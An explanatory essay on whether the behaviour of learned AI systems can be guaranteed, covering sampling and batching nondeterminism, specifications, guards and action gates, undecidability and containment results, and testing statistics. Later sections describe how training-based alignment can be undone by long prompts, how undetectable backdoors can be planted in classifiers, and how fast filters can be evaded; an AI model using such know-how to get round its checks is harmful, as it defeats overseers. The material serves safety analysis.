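# Whether the behaviour of learned systems can be guaranteed

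## What is being asked, and what a guarantee consists of

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers fitted to data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that people wrote. Learned systems now drive taxis, answer customers and write code, and when one does something unwanted, the people affected tend to ask its makers to promise that it will not do it again. American road-safety officials have in effect asked this of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, whose robotaxis kept passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix in every affected car.

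How much an answer to this question is worth depends on exactly what the makers claim. A behavioural guarantee is a justified claim that a system's behaviour has a stated property, within a stated scope and under stated assumptions. The justification can be a mathematical proof, a large number of tests or a lock on the payment system.

### How training produces behaviour

In conventional software, a programmer writes the behaviour down. A car's control program might contain a line that amounts to "if a school bus ahead has its red lights flashing, stop and stay stopped". After an incident, an engineer can look for that line, add or correct it, and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

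A neural network, the kind of learned system behind most current products, has no such line. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, describe it as a function that takes a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say) and returns another list (a score for each possible label). The function is made of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by a table of parameters, adds further parameters, and passes the result through a simple fixed operation, often one that replaces every negative value with zero. The parameters start out more or less arbitrary. During training, a program runs the network on an example with a known right answer, measures how far the output is from that answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this for a very large number of examples.

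Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on text in the same way. The "right answer" is the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next in the original. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that training adjusts the parameters until tokens that should be likely in a given context receive high scores, and that the parameters then stay fixed while the model is in use.

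The developers then have a file of numbers. Nobody can search it for the school-bus rule, because nobody put one there. If the car stops for buses, that is because millions of small adjustments happened to add up to that behaviour on the training examples. Researchers do sometimes find features inside a network that partly explain its behaviour. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, cites work which found that a language model's refusals can depend on compact directions inside the network. But an inspector could not read and approve such a direction as they could a rule with stated conditions. Each parameter also contributes to many outputs, so an engineer who changes some parameters to correct one behaviour may well disturb others.

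### Five obstacles to predicting the output

*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out that even a "frozen" system, one that has stopped learning, can surprise its owners. There are at least five reasons for this, and it is useful to distinguish them because an operator can pay to remove some but not others.

The most familiar is random sampling. A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and hands these to a routine, the decoder, that usually picks a token by a random draw. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

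p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Hydari and Iqbal work through an imaginary customer-service agent (an agent being a system that takes actions as well as producing text) which has just received a request for a refund. It has four options: look up the order (score 2.5), pass the case to a human (1.35), ask a question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1 these come out at 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. So about one customer in fifty gets a refusal in reply to a message that earns the other forty-nine something better. At a temperature of 2 the share of refusals rises to 7.9%, and at 0.5 it falls to about 0.1%. The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which is itself a deterministic program, and an operator who controls its starting point and everything else about the run can reproduce the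 result exactly. Few operators control everything else. An agent also consults live databases and web pages, and no random seed will keep a web page from changing.

Operators can turn off the random draw and always take the highest-scoring token, but the same input often still gives different outputs. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in 2025 by running a large open model 1,000 times on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The model gave 80 different answers, according to the company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

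The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attributed the changing order to the scheduling of parallel processes on the chip. Thinking Machines disagreed, pointing out that a thousand repetitions of the same multiplication on the same data give identical results. It attributed the changing order to batch size, which varies with the number of other users' requests the server handles at the same time, because the arithmetic routines add in a different order for different batch sizes. Later measurements fit this explanation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found no differences when they ran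 inputs twice on their own. When they ran the same inputs in a batch of 32, the top token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps on one small model, all of them among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading candidates were nearly tied.

How much this matters depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues ran a model that writes out long chains of reasoning on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, because one early change can alter the rest of the chain. Kadadekar studied whether models refuse requests, which is closer to safety, and found after checking by hand that batching changed the answer in roughly 0.16% of cases. That figure comes from a single reviewer and three small models, but it is a reason not to overstate the effect. Routines that always add in the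 same order can also remove the variation, and with them all 1,000 of the Feynman answers were identical. These routines are slower, however. A test job at Thinking Machines took 42 seconds instead of 26, and *CoRun* (2026), which proposes a method with less overhead, puts the loss of serving capacity from such routines at up to 74%. Repeatability helps with investigating incidents, but a perfectly repeatable system will repeat its mistakes too.

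A learned system may also receive inputs that nobody foresaw. A car camera with 1,000 by 600 pixels and 256 levels for each of three colours can deliver 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different images, a number with more than four million digits. Training and testing cover only a tiny fraction of these. A network has to extrapolate to the rest, and its output may not vary smoothly. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* notes that almost imperceptible changes to an input can change the output abruptly.

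Even when the input is known in advance, sampling is off and the arithmetic is fixed, so that the output is fully determined, there is no known general way to find out what a large network will output except to run it. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, connects this with Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility, the idea that the behaviour of some complex programs has no shorter description than the run itself. This is a minor problem for a single input, since one can run the system privately and read the result before anyone acts on it, but it is a serious problem for all inputs at once.

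Finally, some people choose inputs in order to cause a failure. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera image in which changing a single pixel switches the network's classification of a traffic light from red to green. They concede that the example is somewhat artificial, but some modern cars have misread real signs, and an attacker can physically alter a sign. Chatbot users do something similar when they rephrase a forbidden request until the chatbot complies. If one input in ten million causes a failure, ordinary users will seldom enter it, but someone who has found it can submit it every time.

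### Why unpredictability does not rule out a guarantee

These five obstacles make it hard to guarantee the behaviour of a learned system, and Yampolskiy comes close to saying that nobody can guarantee anything about one. He writes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". His supporting proof concerns systems more intelligent than any person. If somebody could accurately predict all the decisions of such a system, they could make those decisions themselves and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the starting assumption.

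The proof is open to doubt, since a person who runs a copy of the program and reads off its answer has predicted the decision without becoming any cleverer. Even if nobody can predict the output, it does not follow that nobody can guarantee anything about it. Nobody knows what the next throw of a six-sided die will be, but anybody can promise that it will not be a seven. To predict is to name the output f(x) for a given input x, while to guarantee is to establish that f(x) lies in some acceptable set A for every x in the scope. A guarantee is possible without a prediction because it only requires that every possible output fall inside A.

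Chess programs supply a less trivial case. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, did not know which move it would make on a given turn, as Yampolskiy himself observes. A program of this kind can surprise its author all afternoon and never make an illegal move, provided that a hand-written rule check stands between the program and the board. The check takes the current position, works out which moves the rules allow, and rejects anything else. It makes no difference to the check how the program arrived at its move, or whether anyone could have foreseen it. (Nor does the check do anything to ensure that the move is a good one.)

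Guarantees are possible for neural networks as well as for dice and rule checks. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a toy network as a running example. It takes two input numbers, and its final layer computes two outputs, y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄. Neither z₃ nor z₄ can be negative, because both come from an operation that replaces negative values with zero. So y₁ is never below zero, y₂ is never above it, and the first output is at least as large as the second for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. We can prove this without running the network. Such guarantees are still possible in principle for real networks, but they are narrow and take much more work to obtain, because real networks are vastly larger and two lines of algebra are not enough.

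Yampolskiy's own position is more moderate than the slogan. He allows that better-than-random statistical analysis remains possible, and he cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld showing that some physical processes can be predicted at a coarse level even though there is no computational shortcut for predicting their details. Similarly, Deep Blue's developers could not predict its moves, but they did predict that it would try to win. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) goes further and questions whether anticipating every step is even desirable, since people use these systems partly to get results they could not have produced themselves. It argues for knowing in advance whether an output will be valid and safe, which requires knowing much less than the output itself.

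The original argument is partly right, because some properties have no equivalent of the rule check. A short program can check that a move is legal, but there is no such check that advice will not harm the person who follows it. For some properties, discussed in the next section, no algorithm can check every possible output correctly. So a manager who hears that a system is unpredictable has learned little about which promises its makers can keep. It is more useful to ask whether the particular property can be guaranteed without predicting the exact output.

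### The parts of a guarantee

Even the promise about the die assumes that its faces are numbered one to six and that nobody swaps it. Promises about learned systems depend on more conditions, and a good one states them. Suppose that the supplier of a refund agent like Hydari and Iqbal's promises an online shop: "Version 3.1 of the agent will make no single refund above 100 dollars without a human's approval, whatever a customer writes to it, provided that every payment goes through the checking program we installed, until one of us changes the agent, the checking program or the payment system." The sentence is clumsy because it has six separate parts, and leaving out any of them would make the promise less useful.

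The property is what the behaviour must be like, in this case that no single refund exceeds 100 dollars without approval. An exact statement of which behaviours are acceptable is a specification, and one instance of behaviour that violates it is a failure. Anyone can check for a failure here by comparing two numbers. A promise that "the agent will not be rude" needs a judge, which may be a person, a written rule or another model, and the promise can be no more reliable than that judge. Kadadekar's study illustrates how unreliable a judge can be. Automatic scoring had flagged cases in which batching seemed to change a refusal into compliance or the reverse. He checked 63 of them by hand and upheld only 17. Most of the others were artefacts of the scoring, such as the same refusal in different words.

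The scope is the set of inputs that the promise covers, in this case anything a customer might write. Kwiatkowska and Zhang combine property and scope in the standard form of a provable guarantee: every input that satisfies the precondition must lead to an output that satisfies the postcondition. In a common example from image recognition, the precondition covers all images within a small distance ε of one photograph with a known label, and the postcondition requires the label to stay the same. This is a real guarantee, but it covers only that photograph and its near neighbours, and a reader who sees only the words "provably robust" could easily think it covers more.

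The strength of a guarantee is whether it says a failure will "never" happen or will "seldom" happen. The refund undertaking is a "never" guarantee. A promise that the agent will never deny a valid request would fail, because the agent in the worked example denies 1.9% of identical requests simply through randomness in how it samples its replies. A promise that it will deny at most 3% would hold, at least for that message. A failure rate like this needs a unit, such as per request, per customer or per day. At 1.9% per request, the agent would deny about 190 of 10,000 requests. If the rate is estimated from a sample of requests, it also needs a confidence level, which is how often the statistical procedure would give a true bound over repeated samples.

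The next part of a guarantee is its assumptions. The refund undertaking relies heavily on the assumption that all payments pass through the checking program. If the shop's staff later set up a second route for refunds, the guarantee will not cover it, and the shop will have to bear any losses.

The version matters because a guarantee is about a particular system, and these systems change. When a company rents a model over the internet, the provider may replace the model or alter the routing and numerical routines around it. Hydari and Iqbal list all of these among the sources of variation that a customer usually cannot control. The parameters alone do not fully identify the system, because Yuan and colleagues saw the same parameters behave differently on different chips. Kadadekar concludes that a test of refusals should use the exact combination of software and settings that will serve the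 public.

The remaining question is how long a guarantee holds. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to the structured arguments developers can use to show that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting, treats this as a claim that needs its own support. Even if a system has satisfied a safety property wherever people could reliably evaluate it, developers still need to show that it will continue to do so for as long as it is in service. The guide warns that it can stop doing so because of an event too unusual for anyone to have planned for, or because its inputs gradually drift away from those in the evaluation.

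### Five kinds of promise

Guarantees also differ in what stands behind them. The table sets out what a supplier could offer the shop under five headings.

| Kind of promise | What the supplier would be promising | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | For every input in a defined set, the network scores "ask a human" above "pay" | Inputs outside the set |
| Statistical bound | On requests like last month's, the agent wrongly denies at most 1 in 200, at a confidence level of 95% | Other mixes of requests; customers who hunt for the exceptions |
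| External enforcement | No refund above 100 dollars leaves the payment system without approval | Everything the rule does not mention |
| Assurance about development | The team followed a stated procedure for data, testing and review | What the agent will do |
| Compensation | The supplier repays the shop for wrongful refunds | Whether they happen, and how often |

A proof and a statistical bound are both claims about the learned system itself. The proof covers every input in its scope, including those an attacker would pick, while the bound covers typical inputs and allows a known proportion of failures. External enforcement leaves the learned system as unpredictable as before and adds a simpler component that checks what it does, like the rule check in chess. This component can be a guard, which inspects an output before release and passes or blocks it, or an action gate, which checks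 each action before it takes effect and can stop it. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that a gate that observes every action and can stop any of them exactly enforces any policy that is a list of forbidden actions. They conclude that controlling an agent's actions at the boundary of the system is better than judging in advance the text that requests them.

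The last two rows are weaker as statements about behaviour. Careful development makes failures less likely, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang assume that assurance must include regulated processes and clear accountability alongside any proofs. But a team can follow every step of its procedure and still ship a system that fails. A promise of compensation is not a claim about behaviour, and a supplier could honour it in full while its system failed every day. Such a promise can still be what a customer most needs, and it gives the supplier a reason to prevent failures, but Waymo was not asked who would pay for them.

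Amer and colleagues want anyone who proposes such a system to say exactly what they are assuring, and to distinguish between proved guarantees, measured reliability and untested expectation. Many assurances about AI products probably belong in the third group. They may turn out to be right, but nothing yet justifies them, so they are not guarantees.

### The gap between a specification and what people want

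Suppose the refund gate works perfectly. A customer asks for a refund on a 450-dollar order that he says is faulty but has already sold to someone else, and he asks for the money in five parts. The agent makes five refunds of 90 dollars, and the gate lets each one through because it is below 100 dollars. Every action has met the specification and the supplier has kept its promise, but the shop has lost 450 dollars on a bogus claim that no human reviewed, which is what the limit was meant to prevent.

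The shop can limit each customer's daily total, but somebody can then get around the limit by opening a second account. Each amendment closes a loophole that someone has noticed and brings the rule closer to the shop's aim of not giving money to people who are not owed it, but the rule may never match that aim completely. Real cases have the same problem. According to The Straits Times, one of the incidents that the Austin school district recorded involved a driverless car that stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. A specification that read only "stop for the school bus" would have counted this as a success.

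A specification could require the agent to pay only what the shop really owes, but no gate can look up what that is. Generally, the closer a specification comes to what people care about, the harder it is for any mechanism to check. Amer and colleagues make this point about text. A list of banned phrases is easy to enforce exactly but also easy to evade. Banning harmful meaning instead would be closer to what people want, but such a ban cannot be enforced exactly.

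Tightening the rule also has risks. If the shop lowers the limit to 20 dollars, fraud becomes harder, but honest customers wait days for a human to approve the return of a kettle. In more serious settings, the rule may block a warning or a remedy that someone needed. Amer and colleagues argue that even a system that lets nothing unsafe through can therefore create danger by what it withholds. So they want a named person or institution to have the information, time and authority to challenge the rule, rewrite it or suspend the system. They do not think a human who merely clicks "approve" at the end of the process meets that description.

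## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Mathematicians have known since 1936 that some guarantees about software are impossible. Over the past decade, researchers have applied the original proofs, along with newer ones from cryptography, to AI systems. Some have concluded that nobody could ever contain a superintelligent machine or reliably filter a language model's output. These theorems apply only where their assumptions hold, so anyone deciding whether to trust the shop's refund agent needs to know what each theorem assumes and whether the agent meets those assumptions.

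### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, given the text of any program and an input, whether the program eventually stops or runs for ever. A problem like this is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable.

The usual proof starts by assuming that there is a checker that always gives the right answer. We can then write a program, called Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the checker returns "stops", Contrary loops for ever, and if it returns "runs for ever", Contrary stops. When Contrary receives its own text, whichever answer the checker returns about Contrary is wrong, so there can be no such checker.

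This may look like a logician's trick with no bearing on refunds, but it carries over to questions that people care about. Consider a small program:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
refund(450)
```

The program checks the even numbers from 4 upward (4 is 2 + 2, 6 is 3 + 3, 8 is 3 + 5) and pays out 450 dollars if it ever reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have been trying to find out whether such a number exists since 1742. Running the program and waiting may never answer the question, because a program that has paid nothing after a billion steps may still pay later.

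If we replace the first three lines with any other program that makes no payments of its own, the result makes a refund if and only if the new part stops. A checker that could tell whether any given program will ever make a refund would therefore also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction. Henry Gordon Rice generalised it in 1953. Rice's theorem states that every property of what programs do is undecidable, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem does not apply to "is shorter than 100 lines", because that property concerns a program's text. It also does not apply to "makes a refund within the first million steps", which anyone can check by running the program for a million steps.

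Unfortunately, it is harder to confirm that a program is safe than that it is harmful. A long enough trial run will reveal any forbidden payment a program is going to make, but if the program never makes one, there may be no point at which a tester can stop and declare it safe. Amer and colleagues show that some procedure lists all the harmful programs, but no procedure lists all the safe ones.

### Containment, and why one proof can be enough

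The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016). They define a superintelligent machine as a program that can carry out any computation that any other program can, and whose input is the state of the world, which may be arbitrarily complex. They call such a machine containable if some control procedure stops it whenever its actions would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They conclude that no such procedure exists, using the reduction above with an act that harms people in place of the refund.

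This definition of containment is demanding, because the procedure must never stop a harmless action. A control that shut the machine down whenever it could not confirm within an hour that an action was harmless might protect everybody, but it would not meet the definition. The procedure must also work for every possible program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, the field that proves programs correct, gets results by restricting both, and they give train scheduling as an example. They reply that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not operate under such restrictions. They may be right, but this is an engineering judgement that does not follow from their theorem.

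A puzzle about very small programs shows how hard these problems are. Take all the Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape) with n internal states and two symbols, and start each one on a blank tape. The puzzle is to find which machine, among those that eventually stop, leaves the most non-blank symbols on its tape. A closely related puzzle asks for S(n), the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before stopping. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n. If one did, it would solve the halting problem for these machines, because a machine that is still running after S(n) steps will never stop. In 2016 the five-state case was still open, because nobody had been able to determine whether about 40 of the machines ever stop.

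Nine years later, an online collaboration proved that S(5) is 47,176,870 (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*). Their proof, which they checked with the proof assistant Coq, establishes whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts, even though there is still no general method for deciding whether a machine halts.

Undecidability means that no single method answers every question in an infinite family. Somebody may still be able to prove the one answer they need, and a buyer usually needs an answer about one system. The proof may be slow to arrive. The busy beaver value S(5), for example, was the first new one to be proved in over 40 years. Since no procedure lists all the safe programs, any trustworthy method of proof will fail to prove some safe programs safe. But developers can choose to build a system that their method can prove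 safe.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour. But they point out that developers can build models that do meet it from a finite set of operations they have already proved acceptable. They therefore recommend guaranteeing behaviour through a model's design instead of inspecting the model after training. They would also require every model to reach an end state in a finite number of steps. The main doubt is whether models built this way could do what people now expect of a chatbot.

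Many neural networks always halt, because one pass through a network of fixed size takes a fixed number of multiplications and additions. If the set of possible inputs is also finite, whether the network ever fails is decidable, since one could in principle test every input. A car camera can produce far too many different images to test, so for an image classifier the obstacle is the amount of computation. Undecidability matters more for systems that write programs for others to run or that work with no limit on time and memory.

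### When a perfect guard exists

Operators often leave the model unchanged and use a guard to check its output. Amer and colleagues worked out when such a guard can be perfect, in a preprint technical report. In their formal model, a generator takes a prompt and a seed for its random choices and produces a text. A policy is a fixed set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that receives the prompt and the text and always returns either "block" or "pass". It is easy to build a guard that is sound, meaning that it lets no forbidden text through, because a guard that blocks everything is sound. It is equally easy to build one that never blocks a permitted text. An exact guard meets both conditions. They prove (Theorem 1) that if the generator can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

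If the policy is decidable, some algorithm can tell forbidden texts from permitted ones, and that algorithm can serve as the guard.

For the other direction, suppose that an exact guard exists, and take any text w. The guard's input is a prompt and a text, and it only has to be right about texts that the generator could produce in reply to that prompt. To find a suitable prompt for w, we run the generator on each pair of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until it produces w. The search must end, because we assumed that the generator can produce every text. Given that prompt and w, the guard correctly determines whether w is forbidden. Since this works for every w, the policy is decidable.

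If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections to the procedure just described, and the policy would be decidable. In particular, a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. Using a more capable language model as the guard does not help, because a language model is also a program. Randomness does not help either, because a guard that makes random choices will still be wrong at least half the time on some text.

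So everything depends on whether the policy is decidable, and a small change of wording can alter that.

| Block every output that is or contains ... | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | One pass through the text is enough |
| a false statement of arithmetic that uses addition but not multiplication | Yes | An algorithm settles every such statement |
| a false statement of arithmetic that uses both | No | It follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem |
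| a program that performs a forbidden action in its first million steps on a given input | Yes | Run it for a million steps |
| a program that ever performs a forbidden action on that input | No | The halting problem reduces to it |

The arithmetic cases show that a policy against falsehoods can be decidable. The shop's returns policy is a short list of facts, so checking a reply against it does not raise the kind of problem Gödel identified, although the checker must still work out what a loosely worded reply means. For the full language of arithmetic, training the generator to be truthful instead of using a guard does not avoid the impossibility. Amer and colleagues prove that any generator that produces only true statements of arithmetic must miss infinitely many true ones.

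They also consider outputs that do harm through the person who reads them. They can prove undecidability only for an idealised reader who carries out any program exactly as written, with unlimited time and memory, and they state that this is not a theorem about persuasion. Nobody has therefore shown that "harmful advice" is undecidable in the mathematical sense, and the more immediate problem is that nobody has defined it precisely enough for the question to arise.

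### What the guard theorem leaves open

A language model with a maximum output length cannot produce every finite text, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it. There are only finitely many texts up to any given length, so an exact guard exists, at least in the form of an enormous list of texts to block. But for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the correct guard for every length limit. Amer and colleagues add that the guard for a particular limit need not be unobtainable or even computationally demanding.

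The theorem also sets no minimum on how often a guard errs in practice, because it does not depend on how likely each text is. Whatever a model's mix of outputs in use, some finite collection of texts covers 99.9% of it. A guard that passes the permitted texts in that collection and blocks everything else is sound, and it wrongly blocks at most one output in a thousand. Someone still has to determine which texts in the collection are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do this for every collection.

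But a low average is little protection against people who search for the errors. Amer and colleagues show that if a fraction α of uses come from an adversary who gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each such output causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from an adversary who succeeds one time in ten, and each success costs the shop 5,000 dollars. The shop then loses at least 50 cents per request on average, even if the guard hardly ever errs with ordinary customers. The values of α, σ and λ have to come from evidence about attackers, since the theorem does not supply them.

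Finally, the theorem does not rule out proofs about particular systems. Amer and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel that its developers proved correct. The theorem also does not rule out their exact action gate, because such a gate only has to recognise the next action, not predict the whole run.

They advise anyone who writes a rule about meaning or effect to replace "the system shall never output X" with a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, and to say who reviews the cases that the guard gets wrong. The shop's contract might allow one reply in 2,000 to misstate a customer's rights on requests like last month's, and one in 50 when a hired team spends a week trying to provoke such replies. This advice would be good even if every policy were decidable, because any rule that depends on a fallible judge will produce errors, and a contract that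 forbids errors gives the supplier a reason to hide them.

### Behaviours that training makes rare

Developers also train language models to avoid certain behaviours, and this usually makes the behaviours rarer without eliminating them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied what such training can guarantee against a user who chooses the prompt. They write the probability distribution P over the model's text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

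P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The weight α must be greater than zero but may be tiny. Every sentence has a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question. Two further premises are that the ill-behaved component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt, and that this component remains distinguishable from the well-behaved one. The number β measures how distinguishable they are. It is the average, over sentences the ill-behaved component produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier that component is to produce the sentence than the well-behaved one.

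Under these premises, for every ε greater than zero there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score falls below γ + ε. The number of sentences that is guaranteed to be enough is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the bad behaviour much rarer adds little to the guaranteed length. If further training cuts α by a factor of a thousand, the guaranteed length grows by log 1000 divided by β. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Meta's LLaMA models, so the increase is between 0.3 and 1.4 sentences. They also prove that standing instructions from the operator, or choosing the best of several replies, lengthen the prompt needed to produce the bad behaviour, but some prompt can still produce it.

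If the premises hold, a supplier whose training has only made a behaviour rare cannot promise that it will never occur, whatever a customer writes. The main objection is that the premises may already assume most of the theorem's conclusion. Wolf and colleagues write in their abstract that the result covers any behaviour with a finite probability, "within the limits of this framework". Besides a non-zero probability, the theorem requires a component of the model that goes on behaving badly after every prompt, and a model whose bad outputs are isolated slips may not contain one. The theorem therefore does not show that some prompt will make a model do anything at all, even though the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives every token some probability above zero.

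Wolf and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the mixture one analysable way to describe a model, and they leave to future work the question of how far real models decompose this way. Nobody can extract the components from an actual model, so their experiments used separately trained models as stand-ins. The results roughly matched the theory, which is some evidence that the premises bear on real models. However, the theorem covers only a model with fixed parameters, on its own. It gives no failure rate for ordinary customers, and it does not cover a gate on the payment system. They note that a strict limit on prompt length might also help, since a better trained model takes a longer prompt to misbehave.

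### Backdoors and dishonest trainers

The discussion so far has assumed that the trainer is honest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider whether a bank could detect a backdoor planted by the outside company it pays to train a classifier for loan applications. The backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by changing a few details of the application.

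"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results about a company that trains a loan classifier for a bank. If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can plant a backdoor in any classifier, and the bank has no feasible way to find even one application on which the altered and original classifiers disagree. This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most internet commerce. If the bank can read every parameter and all the training data, the paper proves undetectability only for certain simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer. This second result assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

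Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. This seems right for a buyer who relies on tests alone. The result does not show that honestly trained systems contain backdoors, and the paper leaves open whether somebody could hide one equally well from a full inspection of a large modern network. There are also defences that do not depend on detection. The company could prove that it had run the agreed training procedure with properly random choices, although such proofs take a lot of computation and do not help a bank that is also paying for the company's expertise. The bank could add random noise to each application before classifying it, which works if it knows roughly how large the secret alterations are. Or it could demand a mathematical proof with each model that small changes to an application never flip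 the decision. No valid proof exists for a backdoored classifier, because it lacks this property. The bank would then have to refuse every model, honest or not, that arrives without a proof.

The result also depends on how much of the training the attacker controls. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that a backdoor cannot have cryptographic strength if the attacker can convey the secret rule for which inputs trigger it only through the labels on training examples. If a model can learn the rule from some number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model will not learn it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted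 reconstruction.

The results are compatible because Goldwasser's team assumed a trainer who tampers with the random choices in training. Kaneko also assumes a defender who can see the model's parameters and already has labelled examples of the inputs that trigger the backdoor. A defender who does not suspect a backdoor has no such examples. But the distinction is useful to buyers, because a dishonest trainer is a much worse problem for them than an outsider who has mislabelled some of the data.

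### Filters with less computing power than the model

An exact guard might exist and still be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies this possibility for filters, its term for guards that inspect either prompts or outputs. It considers a prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model and must let innocent prompts through. The filter may query the model during its own training but cannot see the model's parameters. The paper proves that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

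The proof assumes that some puzzles take a set amount of computing time to solve, with no shortcut for anyone who lacks the key. If a prompt's meaning emerges only after a long computation, a filter with less computing time than the model cannot discover it. This is a realistic worry because operators want filters to be cheap to run. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, since one could use it in the model's place, and that it would raise the question of who checks the filter. An operator might reasonably disagree, since paying for the extra computation could be worthwhile if the filter had a narrower job and a more trustworthy maker than the model.

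The theorem proves that some models defeat every fast filter, but the model in the proof is deliberately built to comply with hidden requests. Ball and colleagues concede that it may behave in a contrived way. They answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks, and they cite the theft of over 60 million dollars in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once looked like a theoretical curiosity. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not justify their broader conclusion that filters outside the model cannot make a system safe, because the theorem does not establish whether any particular deployed model can defeat every fast filter.

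Their theorem about output filters is stronger in that it covers filters with more computing power than the model, provided that the filters cannot break cryptography. They prove that for every model there is another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. The theorem is weaker in that they construct the standard of harm together with the model, and neither the filter nor the model can consult it while running. They note that filtering is trivial when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. The theorem therefore does not rule out a guard that checks a refund against a 100-dollar limit. It matters for outputs such as a long business plan, whose harm might show only after somebody had carried it out.

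## What a finite number of tests can show

Amer and colleagues advise replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate. A supplier who does this needs a way to show that its system meets the rate. Suppose the supplier of the refund agent promises that it will wrongly deny at most 1 in 200 valid requests like last month's. The supplier can check this by running the agent on a random sample of last month's valid requests and counting the wrong denials. A few hundred tests can be enough to support the promise. No practical number of tests is enough to show that an aircraft's flight controls meet the failure rates people expect of them. Driverless cars fall somewhere in between.

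### When no test fails

Let p be the agent's true failure rate per request. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so if the tests are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that often fails is unlikely to produce a clean run, so after seeing one we can reject every value of p that would have made it less than 5% likely. The largest value we cannot reject is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

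p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is very close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 10,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. The shop needs 598 clean trials to support its figure of 1 in 200. A target of one in a million requires about 3 million clean trials, and a clean run of 10,000 does not rule out a rate 300 times that target.

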